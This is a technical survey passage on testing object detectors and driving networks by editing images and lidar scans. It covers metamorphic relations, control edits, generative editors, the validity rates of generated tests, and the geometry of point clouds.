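*The Elephant in the Room* moved a pasted object across each of 29 images in steps of 5 pixels. At each position, it matched the detector's new boxes to the old ones and averaged their overlap, counting a missing box as zero. It counted the position as affected if the average fell below a threshold.

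| Threshold | Affected, all positions | Affected, pasted object covers nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.95 | 53.7% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 75.6% | 22.4% |

Most of the effect came from covering other objects, which supports MetaOD's rule against overlaps. Some of it remained without overlap, and how much depends on the threshold. In a scene with four objects, losing one box can leave an average as high as 0.75, which a threshold of 0.5 would not count. A threshold of 0.99 counts almost anything, since moving a 100-pixel-wide box sideways by one pixel reduces its intersection over union with the original to 0.98. The V2X work similarly found strict equality impractical because small drifts in the boxes caused many false alarms.

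Distant objects can interfere with how a detector classifies a region because the features it uses also depend on pixels outside that region. In an experiment in *The Elephant in the Room*, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. The researchers blacked out everything outside the cat's box, and the label stayed "zebra". They then blacked out the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat, and the label became "cat". When they filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog".

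Interference can also spread from box to box. Detectors usually delete a box that overlaps a more confident one. If a pasted object hides the object in the more confident box, the deleted box may return and cause another to be deleted. Newer detectors are designed to use distant pixels. *A Review of Transformer-Based Models for Computer Vision Tasks* (2024) describes one, DETR, whose encoder gathers context from the whole image.

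Context sometimes helps to identify an object. A few grey pixels are more likely to be a computer mouse if there is a keyboard beside them, so a changed answer on a tiny or blurred object isn't clearly an error. The same is true when a detection disappears because its confidence fell from 0.51 to 0.49, just below the cut-off for reporting. A tester can avoid most of these unclear cases by applying the relation only to objects that a person can easily recognise and that the detector reported on the seed with confidence well above the cut-off.

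An unfamiliar combination of objects could also explain some failures, since few training photographs show an elephant in a living room. But the researchers found similar errors when they copied an object to another place in the same photograph. They could not rule out the abrupt edges left by pasting as a cause.

### Adding, removing and replacing

MetaOD only adds objects. *ObjTest*, a tool for mutating single objects, also removes and replaces them, and writes a new label file each time. Its evaluation covered three sizes of the object detector YOLOv5 on two collections of everyday photographs (COCO and PASCAL VOC) and one of driving images (BDD100K).

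To insert an object, the tool strips the background from pictures of objects, and a person keeps the clear, clean ones. A script then lays one over the seed and adds its box and class to the labels. To remove an object, the tool masks it and deletes its label, and a separate network, LaMa, fills the hole with invented background. To replace an object, the tool removes it and then inserts another. It saves the deleted object's class and location so it can put the new object in the right place.

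| Operator | Labels after the edit | Expected change from the seed's detections | How the expected answer can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | One box more | The new object appears | The new object hides an old one |
| Removal | One box fewer | The old object disappears | The filling looks like an object, or a shadow remains |
| Replacement | Same number of boxes, one of them new | The new object appears in place of the old one | Parts of the old object show around the new one |

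Tests that insert objects into a scene need a rule for existing objects that become hidden. If a pasted van covers nine-tenths of a pedestrian, few people would call it an error to miss the pedestrian. MetaOD avoids the problem by forbidding overlaps. A tester who allows overlaps has to decide in advance how much of an object must stay visible for its label to count.

Removing an object from an image directly tests for ghosts, such as a car that the detector still reports after its removal. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) built a metamorphic test for driving detectors on this operator in *Object Removal for Testing Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicle Systems*. *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (2019) also uses the opposite change. When the tester removes the target object and keeps the background, the model's output should change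 by more than a set distance. A model that still outputs "car" when only the road is left has been relying on the road. When the tester keeps the object and alters the rest of the image, the output should stay within a set distance of the original.

When a test replaces an object in an image, the new object may not belong in the scene. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to replace objects in COCO photographs, producing 97,722 new images. They then used vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to verify each new object and judge whether it fitted its surroundings. Testers of driving systems could report results separately for objects that fit the scene and objects that don't, since missing a van on a motorway calls for a different response from missing a sofa there.

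ObjTest uses the Fréchet Inception Distance to measure how natural its images look. This metric compares the features of two sets of images, so a good score means that the mutants resemble real photographs on average. One floating car among thousands of images hardly changes the score, so it can't replace checks on individual failures.

### Control edits

When a detector fails on a mutant, the cause may be the change in the scene or the way the software made that change. A control edit puts the seed through the same processing without changing what it shows. Two controls and a second editing method narrow down the cause.

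| When the detector's answer changes | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| After the editor opens and saves the seed with no edit | The editor's processing |
| After the tester pastes an object back into its own place | The edges or blending of the paste |
| After the mutation, but only with one of two editing methods | Flaws of that method |
| After the mutation with both methods, and after neither control | The change in the scene |

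The control edit that changes nothing matters most with generative editors, because many of them compress the whole image into a compact code and rebuild it. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) tested a forgery detector called B-Free, which separated edited images from authentic ones almost perfectly. Comparisons with images that had gone through the same compression without the edit showed that B-Free was responding to traces of the compression. A perception module could also respond to these traces, and without the control a tester would wrongly attribute its errors to the intended edit, such as an added car.

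Some editors also alter parts of the picture outside the requested edit. *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026) reports that when three current image editors were told to replace a red bus with a yellow taxi, they also changed the viewpoint, texture, lighting and shadows outside the bus. A tester using a simple pasting tool can check that every pixel outside the pasted object is identical to the seed. Images from these editors will fail that check, and a map of the differences isn't enough to judge the edit, because it can miss flaws that barely alter the colours.

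Pasting an object back into its original place tests the effect of the pasting itself. The tester has to apply the same resizing and blending as in the real mutation, because an exact copy of the pixels would leave the seed image unchanged and test nothing. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018) describes a similar experiment. The researchers enlarged each object by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, blended it back over the original, and concluded that neither blending flaws nor differences in lighting were critical. But they were making training images, and a network trained on pasted objects may be less affected by their edges than one that first receives such objects in a test.

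Repainting a car needs a different control, because there is no paste. One option is to change the same region by the same amount without changing its meaning. *What Generation Knows* (2026) gives a recipe. It finds the edited region by comparing the two images and measures the strength of the edit as the root mean square (RMS) of the colour differences there. A harmless change, D, then goes into the same region at a matching strength. If the control image is the seed plus αD, the right multiplier is

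α = RMS of the real edit ÷ RMS of D

For example, if the edit has an RMS of 0.12 and D has an RMS of 0.08, α is 1.5. A detector that fails on the edit but not on the control is probably responding to more than the amount of change.

The editing method can greatly affect the number of failures. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) compares three methods of changing the weather, season or surroundings in a driving simulator. It tested lane-keeping models, which output steering commands rather than boxes. In dust storms, in forests and at night, a model called DAVE-2 left the road 66 times with an editor that follows written instructions and 7 times with one that fills in selected regions. People had rated the first editor's images as less realistic, so some of the extra failures may have been false alarms. Others may have been real, because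 those images were also further from the training data. A failure that appears with both methods is much stronger evidence of a real fault.

### How often generated tests are invalid

A generated image is an invalid test if it shows nothing recognisable or clearly shows something other than its label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured both problems. They ran five test generators against image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, and kept only the images that the classifier got wrong. They had two people from a pool of 220 judge each image, and set aside the images on which the two disagreed.

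People recognised 96% of the handwritten digits and 81% of the house numbers as valid, but only 38% of the valid house numbers, on average, still showed their original digit. The generator Sinvad made 100 house-number images that appeared to fool the classifier, but at most about six of them were agreed to be valid and still had their original label. In most of the others that people could read, the generator had turned one digit into another, so the classifier may have been right.

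For photographs, at least 83% of each generator's valid images kept their label. However, this part of the study used only 20 images per generator, and their original label was always "pizza".

The results vary as much with newer generators. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) reports a study in which 364 assessors judged generated images, including some from a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise. For that model, the share of apparent failures that were valid images with the right label ranged from 4 of 95 (4%) on house numbers to 65 of 71 (92%) on pizza.

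*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) compares three generators on everyday photographs. Raters found that 79% of images from the researchers' own generator kept their label, against 46% and 29% for the other two. The researchers also used their generator to create street scenes, and made the object detector YOLOv8 fail in every attempt. But people rated only the everyday photographs, so it is unknown how many of the street-scene failures were false alarms.

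*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) found that keeping a generator closer to typical images raised the share of failing digits that people accepted from 44% to 80%. The 44% figure is based on only 25 images.

*DILLEMA* (2025) reports a much better result, with people correctly classifying 99.7% of a sample of 300 edited images. That sample came from all the edited images, whereas Riccio and Tonella looked only at failures. This matters because bad edits are more likely to make a network fail. Suppose 970 of 1,000 mutants are valid, and 20 of the valid ones and 20 of the 30 invalid ones cause failures. Then half of the reported failures are false alarms, even though 97% of the mutants are valid. Woodlief and colleagues' false-alarm rates, which reached 75% in one group, also come from failures alone.

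Lu and colleagues provide the most thorough check of edited images for driving detectors. Two people spent two person-months reviewing the edited traffic-light images from one dataset and judged an average of 27.9% unnatural. The share was below 10% for rain, motion blur, changed exposure and scaling, and between 32% and 56% for the other seven edits. When the researchers removed the unnatural images, the detectors' mAP fell by less, so those images had caused some of the original drop.

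### Reviewing failures with several raters

Automatic filters can reduce the work but can't replace the raters. Riccio and Tonella tried two filters that reject images unlike the training data. The filters' decisions matched people's 78% of the time overall, but the filters accepted every generated photograph, including some that people found meaningless. Neither filter checks the label. The filter in the lane-keeping study compared the layout of the road before and after the edit. It accepted 51 of the 87 image pairs on which people reached a consensus, and 3 of those 51 were invalid. It also rejected a quarter of the valid pairs (16 of 64).

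Raters should judge the image before they see the detector's answer, since knowing that it failed may influence them. They should say both what the picture shows and whether a camera could have recorded it. Riccio and Tonella point out that an altered photograph of a dog can look quite unreal and still be recognisable as a dog. Mixing in unedited photographs shows how often the raters reject real images.

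Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters each accept 80% of images at random, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Lu and colleagues' raters practised on a sample of 6,000 images, discussed their disagreements with a third person and repeated this until kappa reached 0.845. Weissl and colleagues report a kappa of 0.336 for their 20 online raters, which is only fair agreement, so their percentages are less certain than they look.

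The rule for handling disagreements among raters also affects how many images are discarded. Suppose three raters each wrongly reject 10% of good images, independently of one another. If one objection is enough, as in Woodlief and colleagues' review, they discard 27% of the good images. If two must object, they discard about 3%, but more bad images get through. Reviewing more failures makes the estimated false-alarm rate more precise. If raters find 10 false alarms among 50 randomly chosen failures, the estimated rate is 20%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

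## Changing scenes with generative image models

A cut-and-paste tool can add only objects that appear in its labelled photographs, which is why Woodlief and colleagues could not add a crashed car. Generative image models don't have this limit. A tester can write "replace the car ahead with an overturned lorry", and the model draws one in lighting that roughly suits the street. But the tester has less control, because the model may redraw things that should have stayed the same. The model also does not supply labels for the new picture.

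### How a text-guided editor works

Most of these editors are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to pictures and a neural network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Many models work on a compressed version of the picture and decode it at the end.

Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GAIA-2*, give the equations for a closely related method, flow matching, which the driving company Wayve uses to generate video. If x is the code of a real picture, ε is random noise and τ is a number between 0 and 1, the noisy version is

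x_τ = τx + (1 − τ)ε

The network learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the picture. Suppose one number in the code is 0.8, the noise is 0.2 and τ is 0.25. The noisy value is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. If the network correctly predicts a difference of 0.6, moving the remaining three quarters of the way adds 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 and restores 0.8. Real predictions are less exact, so the model takes many small steps and predicts again after each one.

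The network also receives the tester's text, having learned from captioned examples to connect text with pictures. Many editing tools make each prediction twice, with and without the text, and multiply the difference by a number called the guidance scale. A higher number makes the picture follow the text more closely but can make it look less natural.

The simplest way to edit a recording is to add some noise to the seed's code and then remove it while following a new description. A little noise preserves the layout of the scene but limits what can change. Increasing the noise allows larger changes, until almost anything can change, including the road.

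Another editor, InstructPix2Pix, accepts instructions such as "make it rainy". According to *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), its training data came from a language model that rewrote captions and an image model that drew a picture for both the original and the rewritten version. The editor learned to turn one picture into the other when given the instruction. Inpainting models redraw only a region that the tester marks, called a mask, to match the text prompt and the rest of the image.

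These methods made several mutation operators practical, but each one leaves the tester with something to check.

| Operator | What the editor does | What the tester still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Turns the car ahead into a truck | The truck's exact outline and distance |
| Removal | Fills the marked region with background | Whether the filling contains a new object |
| Weather or time of day | Redraws the whole picture | Whether every object is still there and visible |
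| Rare object | Draws something that no dataset contains | Whether people recognise it, and whether the system has a label for it |

A mask shows roughly where the new object is but not which pixels belong to it. Testers who use generative editors therefore usually check a requirement or a metamorphic relation instead of comparing the output with a full set of labels.

### How well editors follow instructions

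Wang and colleagues asked 20 PhD students to rate ten kinds of image mutation, with 50 seeds for each kind. Two students scored each image from 0 to 5 on whether it showed the requested change, whether everything else stayed the same and whether it looked realistic. As a check, they hid ten unedited images among each student's questions, and all the students passed.

Three of the methods used a multimodal model, which handles both text and images. The model described how the seed would look after the change, and the image generator Stable Diffusion drew it. The fourth method was InstructPix2Pix, and the fifth was an older, specialised technique for each mutation. For adding snow to Cityscapes street scenes, the average scores were:

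| Method | Snow added | Rest of the scene preserved | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4V | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| CogVLM | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Older weather-transfer network | 4.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

InstructPix2Pix preserved the scene perfectly because it rarely added snow. The older network added snow but also changed nearly everything else. A tester who checked only realism would have chosen InstructPix2Pix and concluded that the perception module handles snow well. The prompt may have put InstructPix2Pix at a disadvantage because it was phrased as a question ("What would it look like if it were snowing?"), while the model was trained on instructions. However, Wang and colleagues found that wording made little difference.

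None of the four generative methods could turn a picture upside down, and all were poor at raising the contrast. A few lines of ordinary code do both almost perfectly. The generative methods did better at putting glasses on a dog, scoring 2.4 to 4.2 for the requested change. Wang and colleagues conclude that testers should use generative editors alongside the older methods.

The researchers also ran the mutants through three image classifiers. On general photographs, the older snow method caused the most failures, between 14.4% and 16.0% of tests, compared with 3.6% to 5.2% for the generative methods. But the raters had given its images only 0.1 out of 5 for snow, so something else in the images probably caused the failures, and a tester who looked only at the failure rate would have wrongly blamed the snow.

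Automatic scores could not replace the human raters. CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a caption, scored the four methods almost equally for adding glasses (0.50 to 0.52), although the raters saw clear differences. One standard measure of realism ranked InstructPix2Pix first, and another ranked it last.

### Searching for features that should not matter

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer image editor to find which irrelevant details change a network's behaviour. The tool, SeFaR, starts from a requirement made up of a precondition, which describes the scene, and a postcondition, which describes what the network must do. One requirement for a driving network is that the car must not accelerate if there is a vehicle within 10 metres ahead in the same lane.

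The tester then lists features that should make no difference and arranges them in trees. The tree for the vehicle in front branches first into type (truck, bus or sedan) and colour (black, green or blue). Most branches have an open slot for features the tester did not think of.

Let N be the network, x a seed and x′ = Δ(x, f) the same image after an edit to feature f. The robustness condition, for every seed and every feature in the trees, is

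[pre(x) ⇒ post(N(x))] ⇒ [pre(x′) ⇒ post(N(x′))]

where the arrow means "if ..., then ...". In words, if the network meets the requirement on the seed, it must also meet it on the edited image. Only one outcome breaks the condition: the network was right on the seed, the edited scene still satisfies the precondition, and the network now does the wrong thing. If the editor accidentally deletes the vehicle in front, acceleration does not count as a failure.

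For a rule about not passing a stopped school bus, changing the bus into a sedan would make the test meaningless, because the type of vehicle is part of the rule's precondition. Mozumder and colleagues leave the choice of which features to change to an expert.

The search works in rounds:

1. The editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, changes one broad feature in every seed, such as the vehicle in front.
2. SeFaR runs the network on the edited images and keeps those on which it breaks the postcondition.
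3. A vision-language model compares each failing image with its seed and names the differences. Software then groups descriptions with similar meanings, such as "blue" and "dark blue".
4. SeFaR makes the most common groups the features for the next round. It drops features that caused no failures and gives low priority to those that caused few.

In the example, replacing the vehicle in front led to failures involving both its type and colour. Testing colour alone pointed to green, blue and teal. Teal was not in the original tree, so it came from the open slot.

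The last step is important because a feature can be common among failures without causing them. The description "blue" covered 69% of the image pairs in the example, but only 11.3% of tests failed when SeFaR specifically made the vehicle blue. Perhaps the editor often produces blue vehicles when no color is specified, in which case they would be just as common among the images that passed.

### Failures and features without failures

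Mozumder and colleagues tested three networks. The first takes a camera image from the CARLA driving simulator and outputs steering and acceleration. The second is YOLOv8, an object detector, which was used to detect traffic cones and pedestrians in images from an experimental NASA rover. The third is a segmentation network for finding big rocks in photographs of Mars.

The tests for each requirement started from 100 seed images on which the network behaved correctly. Each image was edited 10 times per feature, which gave 1,000 tests per feature. The Mars seeds were real photographs. For the other two networks, image generators fine-tuned on each dataset produced the seeds, so the driving tests are edits of generated pictures of a simulated town.

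| Requirement | Feature changed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle ahead | Vehicle made green | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle made blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle made a truck | 10.5% |
| | Vehicle made a green truck | 25.5% |
| Accelerate at a green light if the lane is clear | Whole background | 63.7% |
| | Lighting | 19.2% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Whole background | 90.3% |
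| | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3% |
| Do not steer left towards a close vehicle | Whole background | 85.6% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |
| | Strong winds or sun glare | 0% |

Changing some features caused no failures. For four of the seven driving requirements, including the one about a close vehicle ahead, the network passed every test with a changed background. The Mars network passed every test with changed surface details. It also passed when SeFaR changed the weather without specifying a type, and failed only when SeFaR specified a dust storm, so testing only the broadest features would have missed this failure.

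Mozumder and colleagues report that an average of 16.3% of tests exposed a failure. They had already excluded most of the combinations without failures, so the rate across all the combinations they tried would be lower. They also suggest that changing several features at once makes the network more vulnerable. The results for lighting and poles support this, but a green truck caused fewer failures than a green vehicle of any type.

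In the reported tests of the rover's object detector, changing the natural or man-made surroundings caused more failures than changing single details. This result is the closest to ordinary object detection, but it comes from a campus rover whose images showed little variety.

SeFaR's 39.7% rate for green vehicles is far above the rate of about 0.1% for repainted cars in Woodlief and colleagues' camera test. But SeFaR's driving network was trained with a simulator, and SeFaR's tests check a single decision instead of counting wrong pixels. Neither rate is a reliable estimate for a company's own detector.

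To check whether the edits had preserved the preconditions, the team trained classifiers to detect each one in the driving and rover images, and used a vision-language model for the Mars images. By this check, an average of 93.4% of the edited images matched their preconditions (91.3% for driving, 95.5% for the rover and 99.7% for Mars). The rates were lowest for the green-light requirement, at 84.3% for edits to the background and 71.4% for edits to the density of trees.

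Lost preconditions can't explain the large failure rates. For the green-light requirement, 63.7% of the background tests failed and the classifiers rejected 15.7% of the images. Even if every rejected image was also a failure, 48% of all tests would still have failed with an accepted precondition. But an image can satisfy the precondition and still be a poor test. The network was trained on simulator images, and an editor that redraws the whole background may change their look as well as their content. A control edit would help separate the effects of these two changes.

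### Taking tests from traffic rules

SeFaR needs a person to write the requirements. *AutoMT* uses language models to extract metamorphic relations from traffic rules, 38 from Germany and 72 from California. Each relation has three parts, as in "given that the car is approaching an intersection, when the tool adds a red light, then the car should slow down." Three language models each write a version, and a later step picks the one most consistent with the rule. Human experts agreed with more than 93% of the relations for each place.

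A relation that matches the law can still be wrong for a particular recording. For example, a new 50 km/h sign doesn't require a car to slow down if it is already driving at 40 km/h. AutoMT therefore has a vision-language model describe each recording, then uses the description and the car's recorded speed and steering to look for a relation that fits.

An inpainting model, FLUX.1-Fill, then adds the object, using masks from a segmentation network. InstructPix2Pix changes the weather. Editing each frame separately would make the new object flicker or change shape, so AutoMT edits one image and gives it to a video model, VISTA, which generates the following frames from that image and the car's motion.

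AutoMT tested six networks that predict speed and steering, so its results don't directly measure object detection. It used 384 short recordings from Germany and California as seeds and applied 46 different kinds of change, compared with 9 in a set of relations handwritten by experts. It found violations in 9% to 28% of tests, compared with 5% to 16% for the handwritten relations, and its rate was higher for every network in both places.

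However, most of the edits failed, and automatic checks accepted only 40.7% of the German tests and 47.9% of the Californian ones. The main reason was that the requested change did not appear in the image, a problem that also limited the handwritten relations. InstructPix2Pix's poor snow scores in the 2024 comparison suggest that the weather edits may have contributed to the failures.

Fifteen licensed drivers then rated the realism of 118 of the tests that had passed the checks. Their ratings averaged 3.61 out of 5, with only fair agreement between drivers. In one test, the editor had added a group of pedestrians and removed some trees to make room. AutoMT considered this harmless because the trees did not affect the rule. SeFaR's results make that less certain, because changing only the background altered a network's steering.

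The drivers also judged whether each network's response was reasonable. AutoMT reported a violation in 44.1% of these tests, and the drivers disagreed with about a third of those reports. They also objected to about a third of the responses that AutoMT had accepted. In one case, a network slowed down for an added red light, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop. In another, AutoMT reported a violation because a network kept its speed in light snow, but the drivers saw nothing wrong. These errors come from the relations, so a better image editor would not remove them.

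### Using edits to predict crashes

A metamorphic relation can also serve as a warning system. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) simulate a car and its surroundings in a virtual copy they call a "digital twin". They edit the simulated car's camera images and compare the steering network's outputs before and after. If the outputs differ too much, the system may be close to a mistake.

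In one study, researchers tested DAVE-2, a steering network, on recorded crashes from the Udacity driving simulator. They used Stable Diffusion XL to make one of three changes: a slightly different background, snow on the road or a narrower lane. The lane's direction had to stay the same, so the steering should have stayed nearly the same. They set the editor's strength to 0.2, which adds little noise and so helps preserve the lane. They also required edited scenes to stay within the conditions the system is designed to handle, since snow, for example, is a fair test only for a car meant to drive in it.

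The snow relation gave the best result, predicting 141 of 196 crashes (72%). The best version of an earlier method, SelfOracle, predicted 108 (55%). SelfOracle looks for images that differ from normal driving and doesn't edit them. But the snow relation raised false alarms in 15% of crash-free cases, compared with 6.4% for SelfOracle.

Zhang and colleagues report a precision (the share of alarms that preceded a crash) of 66% for the snow relation, against 37% for SelfOracle. This comparison is misleading because they scored the snow relation on 480 crash-free cases and SelfOracle on 2,848. At its false-alarm rate of 15%, the snow relation would raise about 427 false alarms on 2,848 cases, and its precision would fall to 141/(141 + 427), or about 25%. It catches more crashes than SelfOracle but would probably also raise many more false alarms in ordinary driving, where crashes are rare.

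### What driving companies report

Driving companies have moved from editing single images to world models, which generate a scene over time and can respond to the car's movements. Waymo (2026) describes one that produces matching camera and lidar data. Its engineers can use written prompts to change the weather or time of day. They can also place other road users, change traffic signals and apply what the company calls "mutations" to the road layout. Waymo's example scenes include an elephant, a tornado and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur.

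Waymo also uses the model to simulate a recorded car taking a different route, for instance to test whether the car could safely have driven on instead of yielding. Methods that only reconstruct the recording fail when the new route goes too far from the old one, because no camera recorded those parts of the scene. Waymo's model generates the missing parts. They can be plausible, but testers have no human labels for them to check perception against. The announcement gives no error rate for the generated scenes.

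Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says replaying recordings isn't enough, because other traffic in a replay does not react if the car brakes or swerves. Waymo therefore tests in closed loop, where the car's decisions change what happens next.

Wayve's GAIA-2 can generate video for up to five camera views and edit recorded video by inpainting. Users can set the weather, the time of day, the number of lanes and the position of each road user, which they specify as a three-dimensional box. These boxes could also serve as the expected answer for a perception test, but not a complete one. Russell and colleagues left out some boxes during training so that the model could work with incomplete instructions. The model may therefore add cars that the user did not specify, and a detector would be correct to report them.

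Editing one part of an image may also change small objects elsewhere in it. GAIA-2 compresses each image of 448 × 960 pixels into a grid of 14 × 30 cells, so one cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. Each cell uses 64 numbers to represent 24,576 colour values over eight frames. A distant pedestrian can fit inside a single cell and may therefore look different after decoding.

Wayve presents the next version, GAIA-3, specifically as an evaluation tool. According to *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025), the model can create dangerous variations of a scene, change the scene's appearance to test robustness, and show it as another vehicle's cameras would record it. Wayve says the model cut the rejection rate of synthetic tests fivefold. Without the original rate, readers cannot tell whether it fell from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%, for example.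 The company is also working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate such models for safety evaluation.

NVIDIA's open-source *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025) generates video from segmentation maps, depth and edges, and lets the user weight each input differently in different parts of the image. A tester could hold the shapes of pedestrians fixed and let the sky change, which would make the original labels more likely to remain correct. NVIDIA also offers software that reconstructs a recorded drive and shows it from the camera positions of a vehicle that has not been built yet.

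Much of NVIDIA's material concerns training data. *Autonomous Vehicle Domain Adaptation Gallery*, by Wagwani, Matveiev and colleagues, shows recorded drives in new weather and lighting as inspiration for data augmentation, while NVIDIA's *Into the Omniverse* recommends the company's models for both training and validation. Edits need to be more accurate for testing than for training, because a few wrong images among many thousands may do little harm to training, but in a test each one can cause a false alarm or hide a real fault.

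### When one network checks another

World models and editors produce far more images than people can review, so developers use other networks to check them. In NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, a vision-language model discards poor videos before they enter a training set. AutoMT uses ChatGPT-4o both to describe the original scene and to check that the road type has not changed, so the check still passes if the model mistakes a car park for a street in both images.

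Separate networks can make the same mistake if they were trained on similar images, though sharing a model is the most obvious risk. GAIA-2 learned where road users were from bounding boxes produced by an object detector. If that detector tended to miss people in wheelchairs, GAIA-2 would have had few boxes to associate with them, and a check using a similar detector might not reveal that they were missing from the generated scenes.

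A checker can also reject valid tests. SeFaR's driving classifiers were right 94.5% of the time on average, so a classifier of that accuracy would reject about 5.5% of valid images, or about 11% if an image had to pass two of them. The classifiers rejected 28.6% of the images that changed the density of trees for the green-light requirement. Mozumder and colleagues inspected examples and concluded that the precondition still held and the classifiers were wrong. If so, the edits caused errors in the classifiers as well as in the driving network, and a tester who filtered images with these classifiers would lose some of the hardest valid tests.

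The inspection also showed that the green light was not always clearly visible in the seed. A person can accept that the precondition holds because the road has not changed, but a network given only the image can't be expected to accelerate for a light that isn't visible in it.

The 99.7% for Mars needs a different check. The vision-language model classified each image by whether it contained big rocks, and a model that outputs "yes" for nearly every image would score just as well. Testing it on images without big rocks would show whether it does this.

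Waymo uses a separate AI "critic" to look for bad driving on the road and in simulation. Without it, Waymo warns, the driving system risks "grading its own homework". The critic addresses the circularity in judging the car's behaviour, but it does not establish that the generated scene was right. For example, if a world model generates a pedestrian who fades away, the car may correctly drive through the empty space and the critic may approve.

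Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* finds that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating world models in safety-critical use. Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, proposes that a simulation is realistic if the system drives in it as it would in the real world, regardless of how the scene looks to people or to another network. A tester can apply this standard by recreating a recorded drive without any mutation and comparing the system's responses to the recording and the recreation. Matching responses are good evidence that the simulation is realistic for small changes to the same street, but much weaker evidence for adding an elephant, because there is no recorded encounter with one to compare against.

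## Mutating laser scans and combined sensor data

A laser scan consists mostly of distances, so a tester who edits one has to get the geometry right, whereas a generative image editor can redraw a street convincingly without specifying how far away anything is. The tester can also use the scan's geometry to work out how large an added car should be and what it hides, which would be guesswork in a photograph.

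### Why an object can't simply be pasted into a scan

A lidar sends out laser pulses in a fixed pattern of directions and times the echoes. If an echo arrives after 133 billionths of a second, the light has travelled 40 metres, so the surface is 20 metres away. The direction and distance give one point in space. The sensor also records the intensity, or how much light came back. All the points from one sweep make up the point cloud.

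Because the beams spread out, fewer of them hit an object that is further away. If neighbouring beams are Δₕ apart sideways and Δᵥ apart vertically (in radians), a flat surface of width w and height h at distance d returns about

N = wh ÷ (d² × Δₕ × Δᵥ)

points. Suppose the beams are 0.2 degrees apart sideways and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. At 20 metres they land 7 cm apart sideways and 14 cm apart vertically. A car's rear, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, then returns about 277 points. At 40 metres it returns about 69, and at 80 metres about 17.

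A tester who copies the car from 20 metres to 40 metres without recalculating its points therefore gives it four times as many points as it should have. The points would be 0.1 degrees apart horizontally, a spacing this lidar can't produce. Copying a car from 40 metres to 20 metres in the same way leaves it with only a quarter of the points it should have.

The second problem is that the car hides what lies behind it. The 277 beams that now end on its rear can no longer return points from the road or buildings beyond. The hidden region widens with distance. A car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres away hides a region 3.6 metres wide at 40 metres. If the lidar is 1.8 metres above the ground, the lowest beam that clears the top of the car's rear reaches the road only at 120 metres.

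Inserting a car into a laser scan may partly hide a pedestrian who was already there. Suppose the pedestrian is 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, and stands directly behind the car, 40 metres from the sensor. At that distance, the lowest beam that clears the car is 1.2 metres above the ground, so the scan should contain about 6 points from the pedestrian instead of about 22. The tester has to delete the other 16 points and decide whether a detector should still be expected to find the pedestrian.

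Removing a car is harder because the sensor never recorded what was behind it. If the tester only deletes the car's points, the scan still has an empty region in the shape of the car's laser shadow, and a detector could respond to that gap.

The intensity must also fit. It depends on the material, the distance and the angle at which the beam hits the surface, so a number plate and a black bumper on the same car return very different amounts of light. Simulators have trouble reproducing this, so *Point Cloud Recombination* (Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2025) combines real scans, using robotic targets to produce the added objects so that their intensities come from real surfaces.

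### How exact a simulated scan has to be

Most tools calculate the new points by simulation. *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (2023) corrects a simulated scan with a real one, one kind of difference at a time, to examine what such simulations get wrong. Real sensors lose some points and record some that match no surface. One beam can return several echoes, for instance if it clips the edge of a car and then hits the wall behind it. Simulated objects may also have the wrong shape or material.

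Such details can change a detector's output. In *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection and Its Impacts*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) tested how the small inaccuracies built into lidar sensors affect five obstacle detectors, including one from Baidu's Apollo driving system. They found that removing just two points could noticeably lower detection performance. This is a weakness in the detectors, since a real lidar's output also fluctuates from one sweep to the next, but it makes failures on edited scans harder to interpret. If a detector misses a pedestrian after someone adds a car to the scan, the cause could be the car or a few wrongly deleted points.

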